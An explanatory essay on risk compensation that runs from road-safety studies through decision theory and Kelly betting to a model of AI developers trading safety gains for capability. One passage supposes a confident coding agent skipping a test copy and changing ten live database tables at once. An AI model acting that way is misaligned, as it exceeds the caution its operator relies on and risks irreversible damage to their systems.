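# Risk compensation when AI agents or their operators gain better forecasts

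## What is risk compensation, and how could a forecast cause it?

Drivers at night tend to go faster when they can see where the road leads. A 1992 Finnish study compared 548 km of randomly chosen highway that had reflector posts with 586 km that had none. The posts are a simple kind of forecast because they give drivers early notice of the next bend, but they don't protect a car that has already left the road. Drivers went faster in the dark on the stretches with posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall and may even have risen, according to *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia on safety at work.

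Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has made an activity safer, or made it seem safer. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. How much it matters depends on the offset, the share of a safety gain that changed behaviour cancels. Suppose new brakes would cut accidents in a town from 100 a year to 60 if everyone drove as before. If the count falls only to 80, drivers have cancelled half of the gain, and the offset is partial. If it stays at 100, the offset is full. If it rises to 110, the town is less safe than before and the offset is more than full, at 125% (50 extra accidents against an expected reduction of 40).

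Full offset does seem to happen in practice. The ILO Encyclopaedia also reports that taxis in Germany with anti-lock brakes had as many accidents as taxis without them, and were driven more carelessly. The evidence for more than full offset is thinner. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes found that people in a driving simulation overcompensated on some specific driving behaviours, but a simulated crash hurts nobody, so this is weak evidence about what drivers would do if they could be injured.

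### Risk homeostasis

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. This goes much further than the claim that people offset some of a safety improvement by taking more risk.

Risk compensation is usually compared to a thermostat. A driver speeds up or slows down until the danger he perceives matches the danger he is willing to accept. Together, drivers' adjustments produce the year's accidents, and news of those accidents later changes how dangerous the road seems to them. A safer car is like better insulation in a house, which reduces the heating needed but leaves the temperature the same. Under the theory, only a change in the thermostat's setting, the level of danger people accept, has a lasting effect, so supporters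 prefer rewards for accident-free work to better equipment.

One detail of the theory is easy to miss. It predicts a constant accident rate per hour on the road or per head of population, and it allows the rate per kilometre to fall. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that this is what happened over the twentieth century: accidents per kilometre fell a great deal, while accidents per head showed no downward trend once periods of high unemployment were taken out. So the same record shows either a large safety gain or none, depending on what one divides by. (The choice comes back with AI agents, where accidents per task can fall while accidents per month rise.)

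It is unclear whether the theory of risk homeostasis is true. The encyclopaedia entry argues for it, with examples chosen to support it. Nobody observes the target level of risk directly, and if researchers infer it from the accident rate, no accident rate could count against the theory. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out the arguments for and against, and disagreed even about whether highway improvements prevent accidents or just move them to another stretch of road. It seems best to treat homeostasis as a bold hypothesis. Risk compensation can happen without a fixed target. For example, people can take enough extra risk to cancel a third of a safety gain and still keep the rest.

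The theory is still useful for understanding forecasts, which play the role of the thermometer in the thermostat analogy. If the thermometer always reads two degrees low, the house stays two degrees too warm. Similarly, people who consistently underestimate a danger end up with more accidents than they would accept. Better information moves people towards their target level of risk, so those who were too confident become safer and those who were too frightened take more risk.

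Sweden and Iceland may offer an example of people taking more risk after learning that they had overestimated a danger. When the two countries switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents at first fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend. Wilde's explanation is that road users discovered the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. If he is right, accidents rose because people's beliefs became more accurate. But anything else that wears off after a big change, such as extra policing, would produce the same pattern.

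### Protection and forecasts

Seat belts and storm warnings both count as safety measures, and they work in different ways. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing the largest risks from AI, use a rough equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. In the paper's car example, driving slower reduces the hazard, choosing less dangerous roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability. Protection reduces vulnerability by making an accident less harmful. A forecast of when or where an accident is likely mostly reduces exposure, by letting people be somewhere else.

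A forecast protects people only if someone acts differently because of it, unlike a seat belt, which protects a driver who never thinks about it. This makes risk compensation harder to separate from the benefit, since the safety gain and the extra risk both come from changes in behavior.

Suppose a fishing skipper has 100 possible sailing days in a season, 20 of them stormy. Without forecasts, he is cautious and sails on only 30 days, chosen at random, so he meets 6 storms on average. Now he gets a forecast that labels 80 of the days safe, and storms come on only 4 of them. If he still sails on only 30 days, all of them labeled safe, he meets an average of 1.5 storms instead of 6, because the forecast has changed only which days he sails.

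He will probably sail more often, because most of the days he used to spend in harbour were good fishing days. The catch he gave up on those days is an example of restraint, meaning benefit that someone forgoes because of fear of an accident. The forecast removes much of the reason for restraint. If he sails on all 80 cleared days, the forecast is right about 76 of them and he meets 4 storms, which is still fewer than the 6 he met without it. The offset is about 56%, because he meets 2.5 of the 4.5 storms that he could have avoided. If he also starts going further out, where a storm does twice the damage, his expected damage equals that of 8 of the old storms, so the offset is more than full.

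The skipper isn't necessarily making a mistake. He has 80 catches instead of 30 and may well think that is worth the extra damage, though his crew or his insurer might disagree.

### Calibration, exposure and tail risk

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If the skipper's forecast gives a 5% chance of a storm on each of the 80 cleared days, and storms come on 4 of them, it is well calibrated. If it gives 1% on those days, it is overconfident, and a skipper who would accept a 2% risk but not a 5% one will sail when he would have stayed home had he known the true risk. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecast of 20% for every day of the season would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help him choose a day.

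Exposure is how much can be lost by acting, and it depends on the size, frequency and reach of the actions. An AI trading agent that may place 10 orders a day of up to $1,000 each can lose at most $10,000 a day, assuming no order can lose more than its value. If its operator raises the limits to 40 orders a day of up to $5,000 each, it can lose up to $200,000 a day. Its exposure is then 20 times as large, although the quality of its predictions hasn't changed.

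Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, very large losses, as distinct from the average loss. If one agent loses $1,000 on one task in 10, and another loses $1 million on one task in 10,000, both lose $100 per task on average. But after 1,000 tasks there is a 90% chance that the second agent has lost nothing, and anyone who judges by the record will trust it more. The feedback loop in Wilde's theory has the same weakness, since people can only adjust to accidents that happen often enough to notice.

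### Two routes for AI

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its permissions and supervises it. The term "operator" also includes the agent's developer. Either the agent or its operator could respond to a better forecast by taking more risk.

An agent might itself take more risks when its forecasts improve. A coding agent that is unsure whether a change to a database will work has reason to try it on a copy first, or to ask. One that predicts success with 99% confidence may go straight to the live database, and may change ten tables at once instead of one. This can only happen if the agent acts on its predictions, which it may not do. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, ran 56 agents that bet on World Cup matches and logged their reasoning. In 24% of the bets,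 the agent acted against the outcome that its own reasoning most supported, and 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to their own stated probabilities. This is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor's press release about football betting, but it suggests that an agent with a better forecast may not act in proportion to it.

An operator can compensate by widening the agent's scope, which is the tasks, permissions and unsupervised time that the operator gives it. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines, so an agent that succeeds on 99% of its tasks has two nines and one that succeeds on 99.9% has three. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. If the operator then assigns ten times as many tasks, the average number of failures is unchanged, because 100 tasks with two nines and 1,000 tasks with three both produce one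 failure on average. If the new tasks are also more consequential, the losses grow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compared this to a skilled mountaineering guide whose clients end up on harder climbs.

This can happen even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. A test that gives the old and new agents the same tasks will show only the improvement, because the operator responds outside the test.

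Risk compensation can also occur when people act on an AI forecast themselves, with no agent involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's probabilities differ from the market's prices. Its portfolio started at $100,000 and had gained 6% since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, published in September 2026. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Mantic, another forecasting start-up, said that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Neither article shows whether FutureSearch or Mantic's customers now risk more in total than they did before.

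Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) briefly discuss risk compensation by operators. They consider the objection that work in their own field, AI safety, could create a false perception of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies lacked credible safety efforts to begin with, but that the community should guard against a false sense of security in future.

### The case for foresight

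A simple and fairly strong counterargument is that an agent that foresees consequences better will cause fewer accidents. An accident is by definition something the agent did not intend, so if the agent sees one coming and cares about avoiding it, it will do something else. Better foresight should therefore remove accidents and add none. The argument also covers risk compensation, since an agent with very good foresight would foresee the dangers of its own larger actions and hold back when they were not worth it.

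Hendrycks and Mazeika write that improving an agent's world model, its internal picture of how its surroundings work and will respond to its actions, makes the agent more generally capable but can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. They add that systems that plan over longer periods can accomplish harder goals, and might also act more prudently and avoid irreversible steps. They offer both points as examples of what can happen and don't support them with an experiment. They also warn that more intelligent models could more easily act destructively or be used maliciously.

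For a fixed task, the argument looks roughly right, but the words "worth it" are a problem. An agent or operator that weighs benefits against accidents will accept more accidents if the benefits grow enough, as the skipper did, and better foresight doesn't prevent that. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a related point about safety research in general: a better score on a safety metric improves safety if all else is equal, but often capabilities have improved too. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the tasks stay fixed.

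The quality of the forecasts also matters. On questions about world events, AI systems in late 2026 are close to the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human baseline dates from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes this in *Not So Fast* but admits that its own comparison is small. In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 by summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.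 The bots are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms.

An agent about to act, however, needs a different sort of forecast, one of what will happen *if* it does this rather than that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 essay, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder, because in the real world nobody can see what the other choice would have led to. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change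 only one thing and play on.

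## When does a better forecast lead a rational agent to take more risk?

The skipper who sailed more often and further out once he had a forecast may have been acting sensibly, and decision theory helps to show when this is the case. In decision theory, a rational agent is any decision-maker, human or machine, that gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower a rational agent's expected utility.

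### Good's theorem

The idea behind the proof is that an agent can always ignore a forecast and do what it would have done without it. So it can't expect to do worse by having the forecast, and it expects to do better if some forecasts would change its choice.

In symbols, let V(a, k) be the utility that action a contributes on the occasions when forecast k arrives, weighted by how likely those occasions are. An agent without the forecast has to pick one action for all occasions, and the best it can get is

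max over a of [ V(a, 1) + V(a, 2) + … ]

An agent with the forecast picks the best action separately for each k, and gets

[ max over a of V(a, 1) ] + [ max over a of V(a, 2) ] + …

The second amount is at least as large as the first, because each of its terms is at least as large as the corresponding term in the first. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government maximising a country's total after-tax income. If the government chooses the best tax regime for each state separately, each state's income is at least as high as it would be under any single national regime, so the total can't be lower.

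Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that an agent gains nothing from evidence if the same action would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. So a rational agent values a forecast only for the chance that it will change what the agent does.

Others found the result before Good. Torsell traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published. One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. A weather forecast can only save him wasted trips if he would have gone anyway, but if he would have stayed at home, it may lead him to go, and bad weather will spoil some of those trips.

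The theorem applies only if the information is free and obtaining it does not affect the events that the agent's success depends on. A skipper who learns from a private forecast that the northern grounds will be calm satisfies the second condition. He may not if his forecast service sends the same message to the whole fleet and forty boats arrive at the same grounds. The agent must also maximize expected utility and update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule, which drops the possibilities that the new evidence rules out and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Pettigrew (2024) notes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the result is different under some other theories of choice, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

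Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which looking makes a person worse off. A clock has a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. She can buy a 60-cent bet that the position is odd or a 60-cent bet that it is even, and either pays $1 if she is right. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so she would do better not to look. The example is controversial because it relies on her having evidence without knowing exactly what it is. It probably matters little for an agent that receives its forecast as a number.

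### What the theorem leaves open

Good's result concerns only the agent's own expected utility, as the agent judges it beforehand. A forecast can raise this expected utility and still make an accident more likely.

Suppose a hazard occurs on 10% of days, and each day an agent decides whether to act. Acting on a safe day gains 1, acting on a hazardous day causes an accident, and doing nothing gains nothing. Now the agent gets a warning system that catches 90% of hazards and never gives a false alarm. Out of every 100 days, the system gives a warning on 9 and no warning on the other 91, of which 90 are safe.

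If an accident loses the agent 5, the agent acts every day without the warning, because on average it gains 0.9 a day from safe days and loses 0.5 to accidents. With the warning, it stops acting on the 9 flagged days in every 100, so accidents fall from 10% of days to 1%. But if an accident loses the agent 20, it does nothing without the warning, because acting would lose it 1.1 a day on average. With the warning, it acts on the 91 unflagged days, and accidents rise from 0 to 1% of days.

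| Cost of an accident | Days with an accident, before | Days with an accident, after | Expected gain per day, before | Expected gain per day, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0% | 1% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The warning never makes the agent worse off on average, just as Good proved. Its effect on accidents depends on whether the agent was already acting without it. When the loss from an accident is below 9, the agent acts even without the warning, and the warning makes it safer. When the loss is between 9 and 90, the agent acts only if it has the warning, so accidents appear where there were none. Above 90, the agent does not act in either case. The offset has no meaning in the middle range, because without the warning the agent avoided all accidents by not acting, which left none to prevent.

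The agent knows that about 1 unflagged day in 91 is hazardous and accepts the risk, so the new accidents don't come from a mistake and better calibration wouldn't prevent them. Over 100 days it expects to gain 70 but has a 63% chance of at least one accident. Its worst possible loss on a single day has risen from 0 to 20.

Accidents are most frequent when the warning is just good enough for the agent to act on, and further improvements make this activity safer. Suppose the loss from an accident is 20. If the warning catches fewer than 55% of hazards, the agent does nothing and has no accidents. Just above 55%, the agent begins to act, and accidents occur on about 4.5% of days. This falls to 1% of days when the warning catches 90% of hazards and to 0.1% when it catches 99%.

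A better warning is sure to reduce expected damage only if the agent keeps to the same activity. An agent whose warning catches 99% of hazards will accept any activity in which an accident does less than 900 units of damage. The limit is 90 with a 90% warning and 9 with no warning. If activities of every size are available, each improvement makes accidents ten times rarer but lets the agent take on activities where an accident is up to ten times worse. Expected damage at the limit is always about 0.9 units a day, because the agent will accept more dangerous activities until the expected damage equals the benefit. In this simple model, an agent that always operates at its limit therefore has fewer but larger accidents as its forecasts improve, and the average damage stays the same.

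A better forecast can do more harm than good when some of the losses fall on other people, because the agent doesn't count those losses. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 20 for the agent and 100 for bystanders. Without a warning, the agent does nothing and nobody gets hurt. With a free, accurate warning that it uses correctly, the agent gains 0.70 a day on average, but the bystanders lose 1.00 a day, leaving the group worse off by 0.30. If the agent had already been acting every day, the same warning would have helped the bystanders by cutting their average loss from 10 a day to 1.

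### How much to stake

In the warning example, the agent can only act or not act. Usually a decision-maker also chooses how much to risk, and a good forecast is a reason to risk more. The best-known rule for choosing the amount comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In 1956 he worked out what stake on a favourable bet makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run.

A gambler can repeat an even-money bet as often as he likes, winning or losing the amount of his stake each time, and his probability p of winning is above one half. Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that to maximise his expected wealth, he would have to stake everything on each bet. A single loss would then ruin him, so with a 75% chance of winning each bet, he would have only a 5.6% chance of surviving ten bets.

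If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth instead, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since the effects multiply, the natural measure of growth is the average logarithm:

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A gambler who bets at even odds and wants to maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth should stake a fraction f = 2p − 1 of it, where p is his probability of winning. He should stake 10% of his wealth if p is 55%, 50% if p is 75%, and 98% if p is 99%.

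Now suppose a gambler's forecasts improve so that he wins 75% of his bets instead of 55%. He loses less often, but each loss takes five times as large a share of his wealth. Averaged over all his bets, his losses rise from 4.5% of his wealth per bet to 12.5%. Before the improvement, he needed at least seven losses to halve his wealth, and the chance of losing his first seven bets was 0.4%. Afterwards, he has a 25% chance of losing half his wealth on the first bet. But his wealth typically grows by about 14% per bet, up from 0.5%.

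Card counting in blackjack is an example of this. The counter tracks which cards have been dealt to forecast whether the next hand favours him. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, put a successful counter's advantage at about −5% to +10%, depending on the cards left in the deck. He makes money by betting more when the deck is favourable and little or nothing when it isn't. If he kept his bets the same size, he would lose most of the value of his forecast.

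Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, call these large bets the rule's main disadvantage. Ziemba and MacLean give the example of Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. Over two years, it had an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling the money he put in, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing it all. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%.

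A forecast can also help by reducing uncertainty without raising the expected return. For an investment with average return m and standard deviation s (a measure of how much the return varies), the Kelly stake is m/s², if cash earns no interest. If better forecasts halve s, the stake becomes four times as large. Each dollar invested now swings half as much, but the investor has four times as much invested, so their wealth swings twice as much as before.

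### The chance of ever losing half

Better forecasts don't make a gambler who follows the Kelly rule any less likely to suffer a really bad loss at some point.

There is a short way to see this. With a 55% chance of winning and a 10% stake, consider what happens to 1 divided by the gambler's wealth. A win divides this number by 1.1 and a loss divides it by 0.9, so its average after one bet, as a multiple of what it was, is

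0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

On average, 1 divided by the gambler's wealth doesn't change. In this example, he starts with wealth of 1 and keeps betting until it falls to one half, or forever if it never does. The ratio is 2 if his wealth falls to one half, and goes to 0 if it never does, because his wealth then eventually grows without limit. Since the average has to stay at 1, he must have a 50% chance of reaching one half.

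With a 75% chance of winning and a 50% stake, the sum is 0.75/1.5 + 0.25/0.5, which is again 1, so the chance of ever halving is again about 50%. It is slightly lower in both cases because a large losing bet can take his wealth from above half its starting value to below it. The same argument works for any other loss. For example, a Kelly bettor has about a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of his starting wealth, however good his forecasts are.

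Thorp gives a more general formula, for gamblers who bet more or less than the Kelly stake. Let c be the bet as a multiple of the true Kelly bet, so that c = 0.5 means half the Kelly stake. In the continuous-time version of the problem, where the gambler makes very many tiny bets, his wealth grows at the rate

g = (m²/s²)(c − c²/2)

and the variance of its logarithm grows at the rate

v = c² × (m²/s²)

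The chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth is x^(2g/v). The quality of the bets, m²/s², appears in both g and v, so it cancels:

**chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1)**

A gambler's chance of ever halving his money depends only on c, the multiple of the Kelly bet that he stakes. If he keeps c fixed, a better forecast makes his money grow faster without changing that chance. Ziemba and MacLean show that some people who are more cautious than those seeking the fastest possible growth would choose a lower constant c, so they too would raise their stakes in proportion when their forecasts improve.

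Over a fixed period, a better forecast raises the chance of a large loss. Compare one of Thorp's examples, a gambler who wins 53% of his bets and stakes 6% of his wealth on each, with a gambler who wins 51% and stakes 2%. The better forecaster needs about 385 bets to double his money, and the other needs about 3,500. But the better forecaster has about a 45% chance of falling to half his starting wealth at some point in the first 1,000 bets, compared with 19% for the other (using Thorp's continuous approximation). Both chances approach 50% if they keep betting. The better forecast in effect speeds up both gains and losses, so 1,000 bets at 53% produce about the same range of results as 9,000 bets at 51%.

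The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The gambler knows m and s, or at least c, and they stay constant.
- Prices move without sudden jumps, and he can adjust his stake continuously as his wealth changes.
- He pays no taxes or trading costs, the money he doesn't stake earns no interest, and he can bet any amount, however small.

The assumption about jumps is probably the most important one for tail risk. Thorp estimates that a Kelly investor should borrow to hold about 2.2 times his wealth in the S&P 500, or about 6.2 times in Berkshire Hathaway, which Thorp expected to return more. In October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 23% in a single day. A fall of that size would cost the investor about half his wealth if he held the S&P 500 position, and more than everything he owns if he held the Berkshire one. Thorp says borrowing so much would be inadvisable for this reason. When prices can jump,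 the chance of a given loss no longer depends on c alone, and the more optimistic forecast leads to the more dangerous position.

### Overconfidence

So far the gambler has been right about his chances. If he overestimates them, he will bet more than the Kelly stake while believing he is following the rule. Suppose he thinks he wins 55% of his bets when he really wins 52.5%. He stakes 10% of his wealth when the true Kelly stake is 5%, so c is 2 and he loses all of his growth.

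| Bet as a multiple of the true Kelly bet (c) | Chance of ever halving | Growth as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 2 | certain | 0% |

Betting too much is much worse than betting too little. A gambler who bets 1.5 times the Kelly stake (c = 1.5) gets the same growth as one who bets half of it (c = 0.5), but he is over six times as likely to halve his money at some point. Raising the bet above the Kelly stake lowers growth and increases risk. At c = 2 the gambler's wealth swings more and more widely around its starting level, and above c = 2 he will almost surely lose nearly all of it.

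The danger depends on the size of the error relative to the true advantage, so it is greatest for people who have a small advantage and believe it is large. Good forecasters bet the most, but they are not necessarily in the most danger. If the gambler who thinks he wins 75% of his bets also overestimates by 2.5 points, he stakes 50% of his money when he should stake 45%. His c is only 1.1, and his chance of ever halving his money is about 57%. A much better forecast therefore leaves him safer than a weak one with the same error.

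Overestimates are common. Thorp argues that estimates of unusually high returns in the stock market are more likely to be too high than too low. A trading system may look good only because someone searched past data until they found a pattern, and a system that does work attracts other investors, who compete the profits away. Ziemba and MacLean also warn that Kelly stakes are very sensitive to errors in the estimated average return. A similar problem should affect anyone who uses forecasts to choose among many options, because the option that looks best will often be one whose forecast was too favourable.

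### Fractional Kelly betting

The usual remedy, called fractional Kelly betting, is to bet a fixed fraction of the calculated Kelly stake, most often half. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the maximum growth rate and cuts the chance of ever falling to half one's starting money from 50% to 12.5%. Thorp also gives the chance of doubling one's money before halving it, which rises from two thirds at full Kelly to eight ninths at half Kelly. In his experience, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something close to it.

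Betting half the calculated Kelly stake also protects against overconfidence. A gambler who does this while thinking his advantage is twice what it really is ends up betting exactly the true Kelly stake. Deliberately lowering the forecast gives the same protection. When Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of $50,000, he used low estimates of its advantage because overbetting is much more costly than underbetting. The test made a profit of $123,000 in 101 days of betting, about $34,000 more than the estimates had implied. Thorp attributed the difference partly to luck and partly to the low estimates.

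Betting less than the full Kelly stake slows growth, and the loss increases quickly as the fraction shrinks. A bettor who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount grows his wealth at c(2 − c) times the maximum rate, so a quarter Kelly bettor gets only about 44% of it. His chance of ever losing half his starting wealth is less than 1%.

Fractional Kelly doesn't stop risk compensation, though. A half Kelly bettor whose chance of winning rises from 55% to 75% raises his stake from 5% to 25%, the same fivefold increase as before, and his chance of ever halving stays at 12.5%. To become safer, he has to raise his stake less than fivefold. For example, a full Kelly bettor could respond to the same improvement by doubling his stake from 10% to 20%, instead of raising it to 50%. Then c falls to 0.4, and by the formula his chance of ever halving drops from 50% to about 6%. His wealth still grows about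 sixteen times as fast as it did with the old forecast. A large improvement in forecasting can therefore bring both faster growth and more safety, if the bettor raises his stake only moderately.

### When the stakes don't change

Sometimes a better forecast doesn't change the stakes. A ferry company with a fixed timetable can't add sailings when weather forecasts become more accurate, and a trader may have a fixed limit on position size. But under a limit on value at risk, a forecast of how much a portfolio could lose, the trader can hold a larger position whenever the forecast loss per dollar falls.

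A better forecast reduces losses when stakes stay fixed, as it did for the skipper when he kept to 30 days. If a gambler keeps staking 10% of his wealth on each bet as his chance of winning rises from 55% to 75%, his average loss from losing bets falls from 4.5% to 2.5% of his wealth per bet, and the chance that his wealth ever halves falls from about 50% to well under 1%. But his wealth also grows only about a third as fast as it would at the full Kelly stake, so he has a strong reason to want the 10% limit raised.

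## Could AI developers spend a safety gain on more capable systems?

When an AI system becomes safer, its developer can keep the lower risk, or build something more powerful and end up with about as much risk as before. The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of this choice. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes models more reliable by rewarding the answers people prefer, may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

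### One developer's choice

The model has a single developer with no competitors. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable to make its system and how widely to deploy it. The system is either safe or causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The chance that it is safe is e^(−C/S), which falls as C increases and rises as S increases.

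After a catastrophe the developer's utility is 0. If the system is safe, its utility is C + k, where k is the value the developer puts on life without the system. So the developer maximises

expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the first in proportion to 1/S. The developer stops when the two are equal, so it chooses

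C = S − k

If S is below k, any capability is too dangerous to be worth it, so the developer chooses C = 0. If S is above k, substituting C = S − k into the formula for survival gives e^(k/S − 1).

If k is 0, the people at the company think life without AI would be as bad as the catastrophe. They then fully offset any safety gain by building more capable systems, so the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.

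Trammell thinks k is more often positive, in which case more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, the chance of survival is 100% at S = 1, because the developer builds nothing. It falls to 61% at S = 2 and 41% at S = 10. If the developer had kept the capability it chose at S = 2, raising S to 10 would have increased survival from 61% to 90%, so the offset is about 167%. Safety work increases survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather risk everything than live without AI.

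The developer doesn't lose by this, as Good's theorem would suggest. Its expected utility rises from 1 at S = 1 to about 4.1 at S = 10. But everyone else is exposed to the catastrophe too, and they may value the system less than its developer does.

### The price of capability

Trammell explains the result by treating capability and survival as two goods that the developer trades off. If S doubles, the developer can double C and keep the same chance of survival, so each unit of capability lowers that chance by half as much. Safety work therefore acts like a price cut on capability, and people usually buy more of a good when its price falls.

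He compares this to a government that wants people to eat more carrots and pays for better carrot farming. Carrots get cheaper, and shoppers may spend some of what they save on potatoes, or they may switch from potatoes to carrots. In the AI case, safety work is the better carrot farming, capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes. With k = 0, the developer chooses more capability and the same chance of survival as before. With k above 0, it gives up some survival for even more capability. For example, if k is 1 and S rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

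The 37% figure comes from the particular formula for survival. If the chance of survival were 1 − (C/S)² instead, it would stay at 67% with k = 0. The important feature of both formulas is that survival depends on the ratio of capability to safety work. Trammell argues that most safety work must be at least a little like this, because a system with no dangerous capability is already safe, so safety work can only improve survival at higher levels of C.

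The order of events matters too. If the developer has already settled on its system when the safety work arrives, all of the work goes into survival. In practice there is usually a delay before developers respond, so safety work lowers risk for a while even if they later cancel the gain. This makes the offset hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change in the months after publishing a safety method can't conclude that there will never be one. (A developer might also respond by doing less safety work of its own, which Trammell treats as a separate problem and leaves out.)

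### The dangerous valley

These results come mainly from assuming that more capability is always worth more to the developer, without limit. Aeroplanes show how the results change when extra capability has limited value. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. So early safety improvements probably increased the number of people killed. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Even if safety were no concern, tickets would be only slightly cheaper and trips only slightly quicker.

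The same thing happens in the model if capability beyond some level brings the developer no further benefit. The table uses k = 1 and compares unlimited benefits with benefits that stop growing at C = 4.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability chosen, limit of 4 | Survival, limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
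| 5 | 4 | 45% | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4 | 67% |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 4 | 90% |

With the limit, survival falls until S reaches 5 and then rises. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this kind of risk compensation the "dangerous valley" problem. In the middle of the valley, a system is safe enough for its developer to want to use it but still quite likely to cause a disaster.

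A sudden limit like the one in the table is unrealistic. Trammell expects the benefits of capability to level off gradually, so that a safety gain always leads to at least slightly more capability. His rule of thumb is that compensation is strongest where fear of accidents makes people do far less of something than they otherwise would. For example, heroin currently kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. He thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than it does now.

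Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial, because safety efforts generally seem to help when people measure their effects. He doesn't claim to know how large the compensation is for AI.

### Are developers holding back?

One commenter replied to Trammell that the model applies only if developers show meaningful restraint. The commenter thought they weren't showing any and might never do so. If a developer is going as fast as it can whatever the danger, a safety gain can't make it go faster, so safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but he expected this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

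There has been more restraint in 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and shelved a planned release over safety concerns. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several other AI companies supported him.

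This makes the reply less convincing. If a company withholds a model because it isn't safe enough, better safety work may lead the company to release it. A company that plans to wait until safety research catches up is planning to increase C when S increases, much as in Trammell's formula. That could still be a good plan, because the company might wait for a much higher level of safety than the formula implies.

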